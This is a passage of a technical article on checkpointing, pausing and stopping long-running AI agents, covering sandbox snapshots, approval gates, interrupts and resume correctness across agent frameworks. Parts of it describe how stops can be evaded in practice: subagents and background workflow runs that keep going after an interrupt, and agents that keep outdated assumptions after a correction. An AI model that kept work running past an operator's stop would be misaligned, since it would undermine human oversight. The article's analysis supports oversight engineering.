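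Strands is stricter and raises an error if the version doesn't match. This is safe, but the run can't continue until someone writes a conversion or brings back the old code. Restate avoids the conversion by keeping each run on the version it started with, but a firm using it then has to maintain old versions for as long as its longest pause. Version numbers work only if developers remember to change them. Diagrid, which sells a competing product, reports in *Still Not Durable* that Microsoft's checkpoints include a hash of the workflow's structure. Comparing hashes would reveal an added or missing step, but not a switch from dollars to cents inside a step.

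Changes to the tools can cause two problems. If the developers rename `issue_refund`, the pending call refers to a tool that no longer exists. On the newest Claude models, even adding an unrelated tool can invalidate the saved reasoning, unless the developers make the change in a way Anthropic's check allows.

A change of model during the pause may be harder to notice. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Claude Fable 5.1's thinking blocks, so if the firm switches from Fable to Opus, Anthropic's service omits those blocks without returning an error, and Opus works from the rest of the conversation. If the harness has kept the blocks, Fable can read them again after a switch back.

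Saved facts can go stale even when the software stays the same. *NORA* (2026), on an agent that does research with spatial data, calls for a JSON state file with a timestamp and an expiry rule, and suggests treating checkpoints older than 24 hours as stale. If the record-moving agent discarded checkpoints that quickly, it would lose Friday's refund request before anyone could approve it on Monday. The firm would do better to keep the checkpoint and recheck the few facts that matter, such as whether the customer has already received the refund.

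### When a summary replaces the conversation

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness of a long-running agent often compacts the conversation, replacing older messages with a summary. Suppose the agent discovered that Canadian addresses need separate handling, and the summary leaves this out. Even if the harness saves and restores the summary perfectly, the agent will resume without that information. The full log may contain the discovery, but the model no longer sees it.

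Compaction is probably one reason *Business Arena*'s builders could not recover the exact harness state from logs and workspace files alone. A complete log contains more than the model had in its context when it stopped, so an agent rebuilt from the log starts with different information. Their harness therefore saves the messages as they stood after compaction, along with a record of the harness and model in use and an archive of the workspace. When a run resumes, the harness verifies the hashes and restores all of this before sending the model anything. The firm should also keep the full log, since it is the only record of what the compaction summary omitted.

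Saboo and Dong (2026), who work at Google, argue in *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* that developers shouldn't rely on the conversation to track an agent's progress. Their tutorial builds an agent to prepare for a new employee's arrival. They say long histories are expensive, confuse the model about which step it is on, and lead it to treat approvals as given when nobody gave them. They recommend storing the current step, the employee's details and the events the agent is waiting for as separate fields, which the harness inserts into the model's instructions each time it calls the model.

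This is good advice for approvals, though the tutorial has no data on how often these failures happen or how much explicit fields reduce them. Its claim that the agent can't skip a step is too strong. In the published code, the tool that sends the welcome packet sets the new step without checking the old one, so the order still depends on the model following its instructions. Rewriting the instructions at every step would also make earlier reasoning unusable on Claude models that check for such changes.

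Explicit fields suit a process like onboarding, where the developers know all six stages in advance. The record-moving agent still needs its conversation, because nobody could have designed a field for everything it might find out about old address formats in 89 turns. The refund shouldn't depend on the model, so the harness should store the approval as a field, and the refund tool should check that field before it pays.

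## How do snapshots freeze the machine an agent works on?

The record that the harness saves at turn 90 can point to an archive of the agent's files, but it can't capture the test server, which is a running program with data in memory. To save the server too, engineers save the sandbox through the operating system or the virtual machine. Doing this once is easy, but agent researchers want to do it after every turn, often for dozens of sandboxes on the same computer. Most of the recent engineering work is on making that practical.

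### Saving files without copying them

A copy-on-write filesystem such as ZFS stores files in blocks and keeps a map of which blocks belong to which file. To take a snapshot, it keeps the current map and stops overwriting the blocks it lists. When the agent later edits a file, the filesystem writes the changed block somewhere else and records it in a new map. Rolling back means returning to the old map. If the record-moving agent corrects one address in a large customer file, the snapshot and the live file still share almost all their blocks.

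Snapshot time therefore depends little on how much the sandbox contains. Tianyuan Wu and colleagues timed ZFS snapshots after several kinds of change, including 100 MB of edits and the creation of 1,000 small files, and none took more than 22 milliseconds.

Some providers offer snapshots of only the files. E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes a pause that saves the sandbox's files but not its memory, so the sandbox reboots when it resumes. The record-moving agent would find its files as it left them, but its test server would no longer be running.

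### Writing a running process to disk

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) is a Linux tool that saves running processes as ordinary files. According to CRIU's *Checkpoint/Restore*, the tool starts with one process, finds all its children and stops each one. It then gets from Linux a list of their open files, the layout of their memory and the instruction each had reached. Only the process itself can write out the contents of its memory, so CRIU injects a small piece of "parasite" code into the process, uses it to extract the memory, and then removes it.

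CRIU restores the processes by creating new ones and giving them the saved state of the old ones. It reopens their files, restores their memory and restarts their timers last, so that none goes off early. The test server would continue from the instruction where it stopped.

CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* lists processes that use a hardware device directly and graphical programs connected to a real display, because the device may hold part of their state. CRIU also can't checkpoint a process with a debugger attached, because it needs the interface that the debugger is using. This could easily affect an agent whose job is fixing bugs. For agents that work through a graphical desktop, *TClone* (2026) creates copies of the desktop that share memory until one of them changes it, and saves them to disk in the background.

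Network connections are a partial exception to the last section's point about open requests. According to its manual, CRIU has an option to save an open connection, provided that something blocks the network traffic until the restore. The pause then causes only a delay for the computer at the other end. This should work for a pause of a few seconds, but over a weekend the remote database would probably drop the connection.

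### Freezing the whole virtual machine

A virtual machine's memory contains its operating system and every process running on it, so saving that memory saves them all, regardless of how they work. Firecracker, a program that runs small virtual machines, writes the machine's memory and the state of its emulated hardware to two files. Those files don't include the disk's contents. Firecracker's documentation warns that taking a snapshot doesn't explicitly flush the disk's contents to the files that store them, so a service built on Firecracker has to save its own copy of the disk that matches the saved memory.

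E2B, one such service, says that pausing a sandbox takes about four seconds per gibibyte of memory and resuming it takes about one second. E2B keeps paused sandboxes until the customer deletes them, so a refund can wait until Monday.

E2B kills a sandbox when it reaches its time limit unless the customer has chosen to pause it instead. Pausing disconnects any program that was communicating with the sandbox. E2B may also refuse a pause request if the computer is still finishing an earlier snapshot of the same sandbox, which then keeps running. The refusal itself loses nothing, and E2B suggests trying again shortly. But when an agent is deleting files, a refused pause is worse than one that loses some data, so the harness should stop sending commands before it requests the snapshot.

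AWS's *Working with snapshots* warns that when several sandboxes start from one snapshot, any identifiers, secrets and random-number seeds generated before the snapshot will be the same in every copy. Two forks of the record-moving agent could therefore assign the same supposedly unique reference number to different customers. AWS advises generating such values after each copy starts.

Larger memories also take longer to restore. *Readie* (2026), a paper on fast sandboxes for agents, models the time as

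$$T_{\text{restore}} = t_{\text{base}} + \alpha S$$

where $t_{\text{base}}$ is the fixed time needed to create a sandbox, $S$ is the size of the saved memory and $\alpha$ is the number of seconds each megabyte adds. Everything in memory counts towards $S$, including software the resumed agent will never use.

### Why files and memory have to match

Suppose the test server reads a table of address formats when it starts, and the agent rewrites that table at turn 70. If the operator restores the files to turn 60 but leaves the server as it was at turn 90, the server may be using a table that is no longer on disk. If the operator restores only the server to turn 60, the files will be from later in the run than the server's state. Neither combination existed in the original run, and the resulting errors may look like bugs in the agent's work.

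By default, CRIU kills a process after saving it. Users can leave the process running, but the CRIU manual calls that option "pretty dangerous" because the process may later delete files that its saved image needs. The manual tells users who choose this option to take a filesystem snapshot as well. At restore, CRIU checks that open files are the same versions as when it saved the process, but this check doesn't cover files that a server read and then closed.

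The gap between turns is a convenient time to save the machine's processes and files, because little changes after the agent's last command has finished and before the next arrives. *Planarian* (2026) saves then, pairing CRIU images of the processes with ZFS snapshots of the files. The systems described below also save between turns.

### When a hundred sandboxes save at once

Saving a single process is fast. *CUSTOS* (2026), a paper on preserving evidence from compromised containers, reports that CRIU took a median of 65 milliseconds to save a process using 256 MiB of memory on a recent computer, and 126 milliseconds on an older one. Either delay would be negligible for an agent that takes three minutes per turn.

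Saving memory becomes slow when many sandboxes share a disk. Tianyuan Wu and colleagues found that 16 simultaneous memory dumps of 128 MB each took 1.3 seconds, and 64 of 1 GB each took 47 seconds. With turns as short as those in their traces, a computer that held 100 sandboxes and saved each one after every turn would receive a median of 17 save requests per second, far more than it could handle. File snapshots stayed fast under the same conditions, so the bottleneck is saving memory.

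The team's 50-task crash test showed that saving less is risky. Restoring the files as well as the conversation helped a live model much less than it helped the replayed runs. The researchers suggest that a live agent may react to missing processes by making "repairs" that disturb the run further. Restarting took 1.81 times the normal median time under replay and 1.55 times with the live model.

### How Crab decides what to save

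The team responded by building Crab, a system that saves only what a turn has changed. Those changes are hard to infer from commands, because a command to run a Python script looks the same whether the script prints a number, edits a thousand files or starts a server. Crab therefore monitors activity in the operating system using eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel.

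At the end of a turn, Crab looks for lasting changes since the previous checkpoint: new or changed files, processes that have started or ended, and memory that a surviving process has written to. It ignores a helper process that started and finished within the turn. Depending on what it finds, it saves the files, the processes, both or neither. If only the files have changed, it pairs the new file snapshot with the latest process image to make a complete checkpoint.

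Crab relays messages between the agent and the model so that it can tell when a turn ends. The agent sends its next request only after its tools have finished, so Crab forwards that request and saves the sandbox while the model generates its answer. If the answer arrives first, Crab holds it until the save is complete, so the agent never acts from a state that Crab can't restore.

In the main evaluation, the team took 100 tasks that each of three agents had solved without a crash. They replayed the agent's recorded answers and injected one crash per task. The table lists this evaluation separately from the 50-task test. Terminal-Bench consists of varied command-line tasks, and SWE-bench consists of bugs to fix in real software projects.

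| Percentage of tasks completed after one crash | Conversation only | Conversation and files | Crab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50-task test, Terminal-Bench, replayed answers | 6 | 48 | not tested |
| 50-task test, Terminal-Bench, live model | 28 | 34 | not tested |
| Main evaluation, Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | 13 | 28 | 100 |
| Main evaluation, iFlow-cli on Terminal-Bench | 8 | 42 | 100 |
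| Main evaluation, SWE-agent on SWE-bench | 9 | 100 | 100 |

Comparing the last row with the others shows that whether an agent needs process images depends on the work it does. Restoring the files was enough every time on SWE-bench, because SWE-bench scores an agent on its final code changes and agents working on it rarely leave processes running.

Crab skipped the checkpoint after 87% of Claude Code's turns, 75% of SWE-agent's and 70% of iFlow-cli's. Across 2,063 hand-labelled turns, it missed no changes, and its false alarms led only to some extra file snapshots. With Crab, runs that crashed took at most 1.9% longer than runs with no crash and no checkpoints, while restarting took up to 1.67 times as long.

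Saving everything after every turn also recovered every task, but how much it slowed the runs depended on how many sandboxes shared the computer. With 96 Claude Code sandboxes, it made runs 3.78 times as long, which is worse than restarting. With 16, the median run took 107 seconds either way. A firm with a handful of agents could probably save everything, and Crab's selectiveness matters more to a provider that runs many sandboxes on each computer.

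Crab doesn't track the harness when it runs inside the sandbox, because the harness's memory changes on every turn and would force Crab to save a process image each time. After a crash, the restored harness may therefore be at turn 2 while the files are at turn 3. If the harness continued from there, it would repeat turn 3, and a command that adds a line to a file would add it twice. Crab avoids this by recognizing the repeated request and returning a synthetic response that moves the harness past turn 3 without running anything.

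When the harness runs outside the sandbox, Crab resends any command that was unfinished when the sandbox failed. That is safe if all the command's effects were inside the sandbox, because Crab has rolled them back. But if the command was writing to the firm's remote database, some records may already be there, so the command needs the idempotency keys from the replay discussion.

### Rolling back in two milliseconds

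*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that frequently return to earlier states. In tree search, for example, an agent tries several possible next steps, scores the results and goes back to an earlier point to try others. When the system was tested on searches for bug fixes in SWE-bench, each search needed about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. On average, only 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the filesystem changed between steps, so copying the whole state each time would mostly duplicate unchanged data.

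DeltaBox stores files in a stack of layers. The agent writes to the top layer, and everything beneath it is read-only. A checkpoint freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it, and a rollback switches back to an earlier stack. Linux already has a layered filesystem, overlayfs, but its stack is fixed when it starts. Changing the stack would mean closing the agent's open files and restarting its process, which took between 0.4 and 17 seconds in the workloads tested. DeltaBox modifies overlayfs to switch stacks while files are open, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

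DeltaBox saves memory using Linux's fork operation, which clones a single process rather than a whole run. At each checkpoint, the agent's process clones itself, and DeltaBox freezes the clone as a template. Cloning is quick because the two processes share memory until one of them changes something. To roll back, DeltaBox kills the current process, switches the file layers and clones the template. Once both the files and the memory are in place, the new process continues from just after the checkpoint.

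A DeltaBox checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds on average but adds no waiting, because it runs while the model is answering. A rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds. On the same workload, a self-hosted copy of E2B took 1,072 milliseconds per checkpoint and 425 per restore, even though it too saved only changes. By my arithmetic, that adds up to about 40 seconds per search in E2B, compared with about 0.05 seconds of waiting in DeltaBox.

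This is an advantage for search, but the two systems restore different things. E2B restores a whole virtual machine and spends 61% of its restore time waiting for the agent inside to respond. DeltaBox restores a process inside a machine that is already running. Its branches share that machine's kernel, and DeltaBox doesn't save files outside the task's own directory. If an agent changed the kernel's settings or wrote elsewhere on the disk, those changes would remain after a rollback.

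The fast method also requires the agent's process to have only one thread and no running children at the moment of the checkpoint, because cloning copies only one thread. DeltaBox keeps connections to the model in a separate process for this reason. If other threads or children are running, it uses a CRIU image, which it writes in the background anyway. Restoring from these images took 9.29 milliseconds on average when DeltaBox had discarded the template. The record-moving agent always keeps a test server running, so it would probably always need the slower method, though a person wouldn't notice the delay.

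Templates also take up memory. With no limit on them, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can discard templates it hasn't used recently, delete checkpoints the search can no longer reach, and skip checkpoints after commands that only read files, which made up 77% of the total. Unlike Crab, it identifies those commands from a list of known harmless ones and repeats them if the search returns to that point.

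The same cloning helps with training, where a developer may want 64 copies of an agent to attempt a task from the same starting point. DeltaBox makes each copy in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds. The researchers calculate that this would keep the training hardware busy 95% to 97% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% with E2B.

### Saving less by asking more of the agent

When memory runs short, *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) destroys the sandbox of an agent that is waiting for the model and builds a new one for the agent's next action, without using process images. It is meant for computers with too little memory for the number of agents they run, where a sandbox can take up memory even while its agent is only waiting. In one example, a sandbox kept about 150 MB during such a wait.

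TenonAgent removes the sandbox from memory only if the agent has followed certain rules. The harness must keep the conversation and the record of progress outside the sandbox. Each action must run to completion as a new process, and any files that later actions need must be in designated folders. No later action may depend on a background server, an open connection or a shell session from an earlier one. *SPROUT* bans background processes for a similar reason. TenonAgent allows them, but it leaves the sandbox in memory if the agent needs one.

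TenonAgent first stops sending new actions, then checks the rules, copies the designated folders to lasting storage, writes a recovery record and finally destroys the sandbox. If anything goes wrong before the final step, it keeps the sandbox. If rebuilding the sandbox later fails, TenonAgent keeps the agent paused and tries again from the record, since continuing with some files missing would be worse than waiting.

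In live runs, 93.4% of the gaps between actions on SWE-bench met the rules, as did all of those on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. The agents' accuracy was about the same with and without TenonAgent. On SWE-bench, TenonAgent destroyed sandboxes an average of 397 times per run, with a total overhead of 805 seconds, or about two seconds each time. On ScienceAgentBench, the overhead was a little over four seconds each time.

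The method did well for one that saves no running processes, but it was tested on the kinds of work that should suit it. Crab's results suggest that far fewer gaps would qualify on Terminal-Bench. The record-moving agent would rarely qualify while its test server was running. An operator could still pause the agent by withholding the next command, but the firm would have to keep the sandbox in memory all weekend or lose the server.

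### The nearest thing to a supervisor's pause

Developers built these systems for search, training, crash recovery and memory shortages, and none of them tested whether a person could use the system to supervise an agent. In the closest experiment, Tianyuan Wu and colleagues ran Crab on cheap cloud machines that the provider can reclaim. Given 60 seconds' notice, Crab saved the sandbox and restored it on a replacement machine. Saving and restoring together took a median of 0.71 seconds, with 96 sandboxes sharing fairly slow storage. One to five such interruptions per task lengthened the median run by 0.45% to 3.01%.

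That is strong evidence that a planned stop can be quick, even when the agent resumes on a different computer. The difference between milliseconds and seconds hardly matters to an operator who needs ten minutes to read a log. It matters more when each system can save. Crab, DeltaBox and TenonAgent all wait for the current action to finish, even if that action is a ten-minute script that is deleting the wrong files. CRIU or a virtual-machine snapshot can freeze the script partway through, but the harness then has to handle a command that has neither finished nor failed.

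## How does a person stop an agent in the middle of a task?

A snapshot can freeze a script partway through, but someone first has to decide to stop the agent. For the refund at turn 90, the developers decided in advance by adding an approval gate, which keeps the harness from running the refund tool until a person agrees. Turn 47 has no gate, so if an operator notices there that the agent is deleting files it was supposed to move, the operator has to send a stop that the developers didn't schedule.

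Most pausing features in agent frameworks are approval gates. Cloudflare tells developers to choose among three ways of pausing based on who introduces the pause, but a developer introduces it in all three. Gates work even when nobody is watching the agent, but they only catch problems that someone predicted.

### The refund at turn 90

In LangGraph, a developer creates a gate by calling a function named `interrupt` inside a node:

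```python
def refund(state):
    call = state["pending_call"]
    approved = interrupt({"customer": call["customer"], "amount": call["amount"]})
    if approved:
        issue_refund(call["customer"], call["amount"], key=call["id"])
    return {"refund_approved": approved}

config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "run7"}}
graph.invoke(task, config)                  # Friday
graph.invoke(Command(resume=True), config)  # Monday
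```

On Friday the agent runs until it reaches the `interrupt` line. LangGraph then saves the graph's state and returns the customer number and the amount to the firm's program, which shows them to the operator. According to LangChain, the run waits indefinitely. On Monday the program calls the graph again with the operator's answer in the `Command` and the same thread ID, which LangGraph uses to find the saved state. LangGraph restarts the node from its first line, as it does after a crash. This time `interrupt` returns `True` instead of pausing, and the code issues the refund.

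Any code above the `interrupt` line therefore runs twice, so a node that began by emailing the customer about the refund would send a second email on Monday. A node that asks two questions can also apply an answer to the wrong one, because LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. If the code skips the first question on the second run, approval for a refund could count as approval for whatever the second question was about.

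LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, the signal Python programs use for errors. A general error handler around the `interrupt` line would catch the exception, and the run would continue without pausing. Developers can easily make this mistake because they often wrap payment code in such handlers.

The gate also needs somewhere to keep the paused run. DataRobot's guide *Human in the loop (LangGraph + DRAgent)* explains that agents on the company's platform have no checkpointer by default, so they can't restore a paused run. An in-memory checkpointer is enough for a test, but if the program creates a new one for each request, there will be no saved run to resume when the approval arrives on Monday.

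### Gates in other frameworks

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, developers can mark a tool as needing approval always or only under a condition, such as a refund above $30. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the SDK holds back the marked call, pauses at the end of the turn and returns all the pending requests together. The operator can answer some of them and leave the rest. The application can save the paused run, including the developer's own context data, as text in a database and shut down until the answer comes.

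An operator can also approve a tool for the rest of the run, and the saved state preserves that approval. If the operator approved the refund tool this way at turn 90, the agent could issue every later refund without asking.

The Claude Agent SDK calls a function in the developer's program when Claude requests a tool that needs permission. The function can wait indefinitely for the operator's decision, but the process has to keep running in the meantime. For a wait over a weekend, the developer can register a hook that defers the decision, so that the process can exit and resume later from the saved session. The operator can also correct a request before allowing it, for example by changing a refund to $40. However, the SDK checks its permission rules first, and if a rule already allows the refund tool, it never calls the function, so an approval step that relies on the function never runs.

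Eino, an open-source framework for the Go programming language, gives each pending question its own ID. CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework* uses the example of an agent that needs approval before booking a ticket to Beijing. The answer can go to a different server from the one that sent the question, as long as both can access the same stored checkpoint. Strands Agents also keeps unanswered requests in the session until the program supplies the answers. Microsoft's Agent Framework and the onboarding agent in Google's tutorial use the same kind of planned wait.

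The framework uses a thread ID or checkpoint ID to find the run to resume, but the ID doesn't identify the person answering. The firm's own program therefore has to check that the person approving the refund is authorized to.

If nobody answers, most of these systems keep waiting. Cloudflare's workflow approvals can wait for months or years, though its approvals for calls made by model-written code expire at a time the developer sets. Waiting is a safe default for a refund but less safe if the agent has locked customers out of their accounts during the move, so the firm might want an alert after an hour.

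### Where an unasked stop takes effect

A stop that the agent didn't request may come while the model is writing or a tool is running. Eino offers the clearest options for handling this. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* explains that a program can cancel an agent immediately, after the current model call, after the current tool calls, or after whichever of the two finishes first.

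Stopping after the model call lets the operator read the model's tool calls before they run. Stopping after the tool calls gives the harness a result for every command, so nobody has to guess whether a database write went through. If the developer has set up storage, Eino saves a checkpoint when it stops a continuously running agent mid-task, and resumes from there at the next start. These features first appeared in an alpha release, so firms may want to test them carefully.

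Strands Agents creates checkpoints at the same two boundaries, but a cancel signal takes precedence, so an operator who cancels there gets a result marked "cancelled" instead of a new checkpoint.

To stop one of Anthropic's hosted agents in the middle of a task, the operator's program sends an interrupt event. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the model stops writing its response immediately, but the interrupt can take longer to apply while tools are running. Once the session is idle, Anthropic checkpoints the sandbox, including its files and installed packages, and the operator can send new instructions. An interrupted turn has the same stop reason as a finished one, so a program that checks only that field could report an unfinished job as complete.

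OpenAI's hosted service has a cancel event that stops the current turn and, according to OpenAI, keeps the session and its earlier work. In the Agents SDK, a program can cancel a streamed run immediately or after the current turn finishes. OpenAI's *Running agents* tells developers to resume a cancelled turn from its saved state if they want that turn to continue. AgentScope, another agent framework, can stop an agent at any stage of a model call or tool call, and a new message can then restart the conversation.

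| Product | How the operator's program sends an unasked stop | When it takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Cancels the streamed run | At once, or after the current turn |
| Claude Agent SDK | Sends a cancel signal through streaming input | While Claude is working |
| Claude Managed Agents | Sends an interrupt event | At once for a model response, sometimes later for tools |
| Strands Agents | Sends a cancel signal | After the model call or after the tools |
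| Eino | Calls a cancel function | At once, after the model call or after the tools |

Typing "stop" into the chat works differently from these methods. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, a feature of its GPT-6 models, lets a user send a message while the model is responding. The service confirms that it has queued the message, but the model doesn't see the message until the service finishes the current piece of output and any tool work already running on its own servers. Steering doesn't cancel tools that have started. If the connection drops, the queued message may be lost, because the service doesn't store it with the response.

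GitHub describes similar steering for Copilot, which inserts the message before the next model call, or saves it for the next turn if the current one ends first. The message's effect still depends on how the model responds to it. The harness carries out a cancel command regardless of the model's response, so cancelling is the better option for an operator who is worried about the agent's judgment.

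### How long "after this step" can be

Suppose the harness applies a stop only when the current step ends. Let $L$ be the length of a step. A stop sent at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long step than a short one, in proportion to the step's length, and on average half of that step remains. The average wait $W$ is therefore

$$E[W] = \frac{E[L^2]}{2E[L]}$$

Take a run of 100 steps in which 99 last 3 seconds and one, a large data import, lasts 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds. Then

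$$E[L] = \frac{99 \times 3 + 1200}{100} = 14.97$$

$$E[L^2] = \frac{99 \times 3^2 + 1200^2}{100} = 14{,}408.91$$

$$E[W] = \frac{14{,}408.91}{2 \times 14.97} \approx 481 \text{ seconds}$$

The operator waits eight minutes on average, even though the median step takes 3 seconds. The import takes up 80% of the running time, so 80% of randomly timed stops land in it, and the operator then waits ten minutes on average. Speeding up the other steps to 1.5 seconds each would raise the average wait to 8.9 minutes, because a stop would be more likely to land in the import.

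Real operators don't stop agents at random times. If the import itself alarms them and they notice the problem as it starts, they will wait almost the full 20 minutes while the import does more damage.

One way to shorten the wait is to set a time limit. CloudWeGo warns that a safe stopping point may never arrive, and tells developers always to set a timeout after which Eino cancels the agent immediately. Its example uses a five-second timeout, which would reduce the average wait in the 100-step run from 481 seconds to about four. But an immediate cancellation can interrupt the import halfway through a write, leaving the same uncertainty as a crash.

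Long calls therefore need a way to stop partway through. The import script could write its records in batches and check for a stop request after each batch. If the 20-minute import were split into 400 three-second batches, the average wait would be 1.5 seconds, and the script would always finish its current batch before stopping. For a command that the developers can't rewrite, the harness could record which process is running it and kill that process when the operator sends a stop request. This may leave some data incomplete, so the agent should check the database before trying again.

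### What keeps running after the agent stops

The record-moving agent might start other agents, called subagents, to handle parts of its task. Stopping the main agent doesn't necessarily stop them. Eino's cancel function affects only the main agent by default, but developers can choose an option that extends it to subagents. CloudWeGo advises leaving that option off when in doubt. An operator who suspects something is going wrong would probably want the opposite default. Eino's separate stop command for continuously running agents does reach subagents, whether it stops them immediately or at the next safe point. In *Cancel While Member Runs*, an example from the Agno framework, cancelling a team of agents also cancels the member that is working, and the framework saves both runs as cancelled.

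According to Anthropic, an interrupt in its hosted service stops every active thread in the session, including subagents' threads, unless the program names a single thread. The service treats workflow runs differently. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes these as programs that Claude writes to run many agents in the background. Anthropic's current multi-agent settings enable workflow runs by default, and runs start without an approval step.

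An interrupt can pause one of these runs but doesn't end it, and a run that is still going can keep the whole session active. Anthropic tells developers to ask the agent to stop its runs, or to wait for them to end, before deleting a session. Asking the agent is a weak safeguard if the developer is stopping it because of its behavior. A spending limit is stronger because the service pauses all the runs when the session reaches it, but the developer has to set the limit when creating the session.

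OpenAI gives the main agent a tool for interrupting its subagents. The service reports cancelled turns separately for the main agent and each subagent, according to OpenAI's guide to session events. The guide's sample code stops listening once the main agent's turn is cancelled, but a supervisor's program should keep listening until every subagent is reported stopped too.

Programs that the agents started may keep running in the sandbox after every agent has stopped. The test server is harmless, but the agent may also have launched the 20-minute import in the background. Running the import there keeps the agent's turns short, so the agent can be stopped quickly between turns, but stopping the agent doesn't stop the import. The harness has to kill the import's process or freeze the sandbox. Closing the window may not help either. Anthropic notes that sessions started from Claude Code's agent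 view keep running after the user closes the view.

The operator can't recall requests that have already left the sandbox, just as after a crash. After a forced stop, the operator needs a list of the calls that started but didn't return, so that someone can check each one.

### Correcting the agent and letting it continue

Operators often want to change an agent's instructions without ending the task. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents respond to such changes. They used 165 tasks on five kinds of website: a discussion forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and a tool for managing a shop. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task so that the opening instructions were incomplete, wrong or too restrictive. In place of a real user, it then wrote a message that added the missing detail, corrected the mistake or withdrew the unnecessary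 condition. The researchers reviewed each message to make sure that the agent needed it to get the right answer.

To decide when to interrupt, the researchers first let the agent follow the faulty instructions to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the run up to a set point, normally 60% of the way through, and inserted the message. The agent kept everything it had done so far. The table gives success rates for the six models, calculated from the researchers' counts of completed tasks.

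| Percentage of tasks completed after the message | Detail added | Mistake revised | Condition withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 54 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 41 | 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| Qwen3 | 27 | 26 | 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 | 18 | 19 |

The messages helped. Without them, Opus completed only 13% of the tasks with a missing detail and 2% of those with a mistake. It completed 30% of the tasks with an unnecessary condition, presumably because an agent can sometimes satisfy an extra condition and still get the right answer. When a message was sent, most of the successes came within about ten actions of it.

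It is less clear how many of the remaining failures the interruption caused. The researchers compared the interrupted runs with runs that never received the correction. They didn't report how often the models succeed when they have the right instructions from the start, so some runs may have failed because the tasks were hard. The models date from 2025, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 may do better.

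The paper's most useful finding for operators is that agents can continue with outdated assumptions after a message changes their task. Zou and colleagues say this happens often, though they don't count how often. In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. After it had filled in the map's route form, a message told it to start from Randyland, an art museum, instead. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the change, but it leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it edits the form and recalculates the route before answering.

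They also varied when they sent the message. Opus completed 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths through, so late corrections didn't hurt it. The researchers conclude that smaller models do worse with late corrections, but their table has identical figures for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four points. That looks like a copying error, so the conclusion needs checking.

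In another test, the researchers split the information the agent needed across up to three messages. Opus completed 21% of tasks after one message and 42% after three. DeepSeek completed 21% after two messages and did not improve with the third.

The record-moving agent could easily make the route-form mistake. Suppose the operator pauses it at turn 47 and tells it to leave out customers who have closed their accounts. The agent may agree and then keep using a customer list it made at turn 12, which still includes them. Before letting it write more records, the operator should check the list itself to make sure the closed accounts are gone.

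## Do agent frameworks resume without repeating or losing work?

If a framework reruns a finished step when it resumes, an agent can send a second refund even after an operator has corrected its instructions. Frameworks make different promises about repeated work. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run won't repeat completed work. LlamaIndex warns developers that work done before a wait may run again and should be safe to repeat. LangGraph saves the results of completed tasks for reuse. Khan tested these three frameworks, pydantic-graph and AutoGen, and found that no two behaved alike and that LangGraph and CrewAI did not behave as promised.

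### Six rules for resuming

Khan's definition of a correct resume has six parts. For the record-moving agent, they would mean the following:

- **Continue from the saved point.** After the crash in turn 80, the agent has to start with everything it had at its last saved point. The framework may rerun earlier code to get there, as Temporal does, but only against stored results.
- **Fire each effect once.** If turn 79 sent a batch of records to the database, resuming must not send it again.
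- **Honour a different answer on a fork.** If the operator approves the refund, then forks from turn 90 and answers "no", the fork must continue without a refund.
- **Refuse invalid state.** If a bug leaves the refund amount empty where the program requires a number, the framework has to raise an error instead of saving it.
- **Use each approval once.** If the operator's "yes" arrives twice, only one refund goes out.
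- **Decide from stored state alone.** Two recoveries from identical copies of the stored state have to skip the same steps and repeat the same steps.

A framework that rejected every attempt to resume would satisfy all six rules, so Khan adds that runs must eventually finish. Khan also wrote the rules as a formal model and used a program to check every state the model could reach, about 7.4 million in the largest version. No state broke a rule, so a framework can in principle follow all six. The rules don't cover a payment that goes through but whose confirmation is lost, and that case still needs an idempotency key.

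### How the tests worked

The main tests replace the agent with small Python programs that use no language model. Where a real agent would charge a card, the program increases a count or adds a ledger entry outside the framework's control. Khan then compares these records with what should have happened. To simulate a crash, some tests raise an error inside a step. Others kill the process with SIGKILL, a signal that a program can't catch or delay. These tests send the signal only after the program reaches a chosen point, so the result doesn't depend on chance.

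The versions were current in mid-July 2026: LangGraph 1.2.9, CrewAI 1.15.2, LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, AutoGen's AgentChat 0.7.5 and pydantic-graph 1.107.1. In an early trial, CrewAI seemed to write no checkpoint files, but it wrote them once Khan had pinned every package's version, and Khan withdrew the finding.

Khan is the study's only author, and the test code will stay private until publication. Khan repeated the tests on other machines, but no independent replication has been published. Khan discloses that one replication record was a copy of the original with the machine's name changed, and now checks for records that share a timestamp. Several of the failures are easier to trust because they reproduce bugs that other developers had already reported, including LangGraph's handling of forks and invalid state and CrewAI's repeated steps. The study shows what a framework does in a given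 situation but doesn't estimate how often that situation occurs in practice.

| Rule | LangGraph | LlamaIndex | CrewAI | pydantic-graph | AutoGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue from the saved point | yes | yes, except in one documented pattern | no | yes | not tested |
| Fire each effect once | yes after an interrupt, no after a crash | yes, except in one documented pattern | no | yes | yes |
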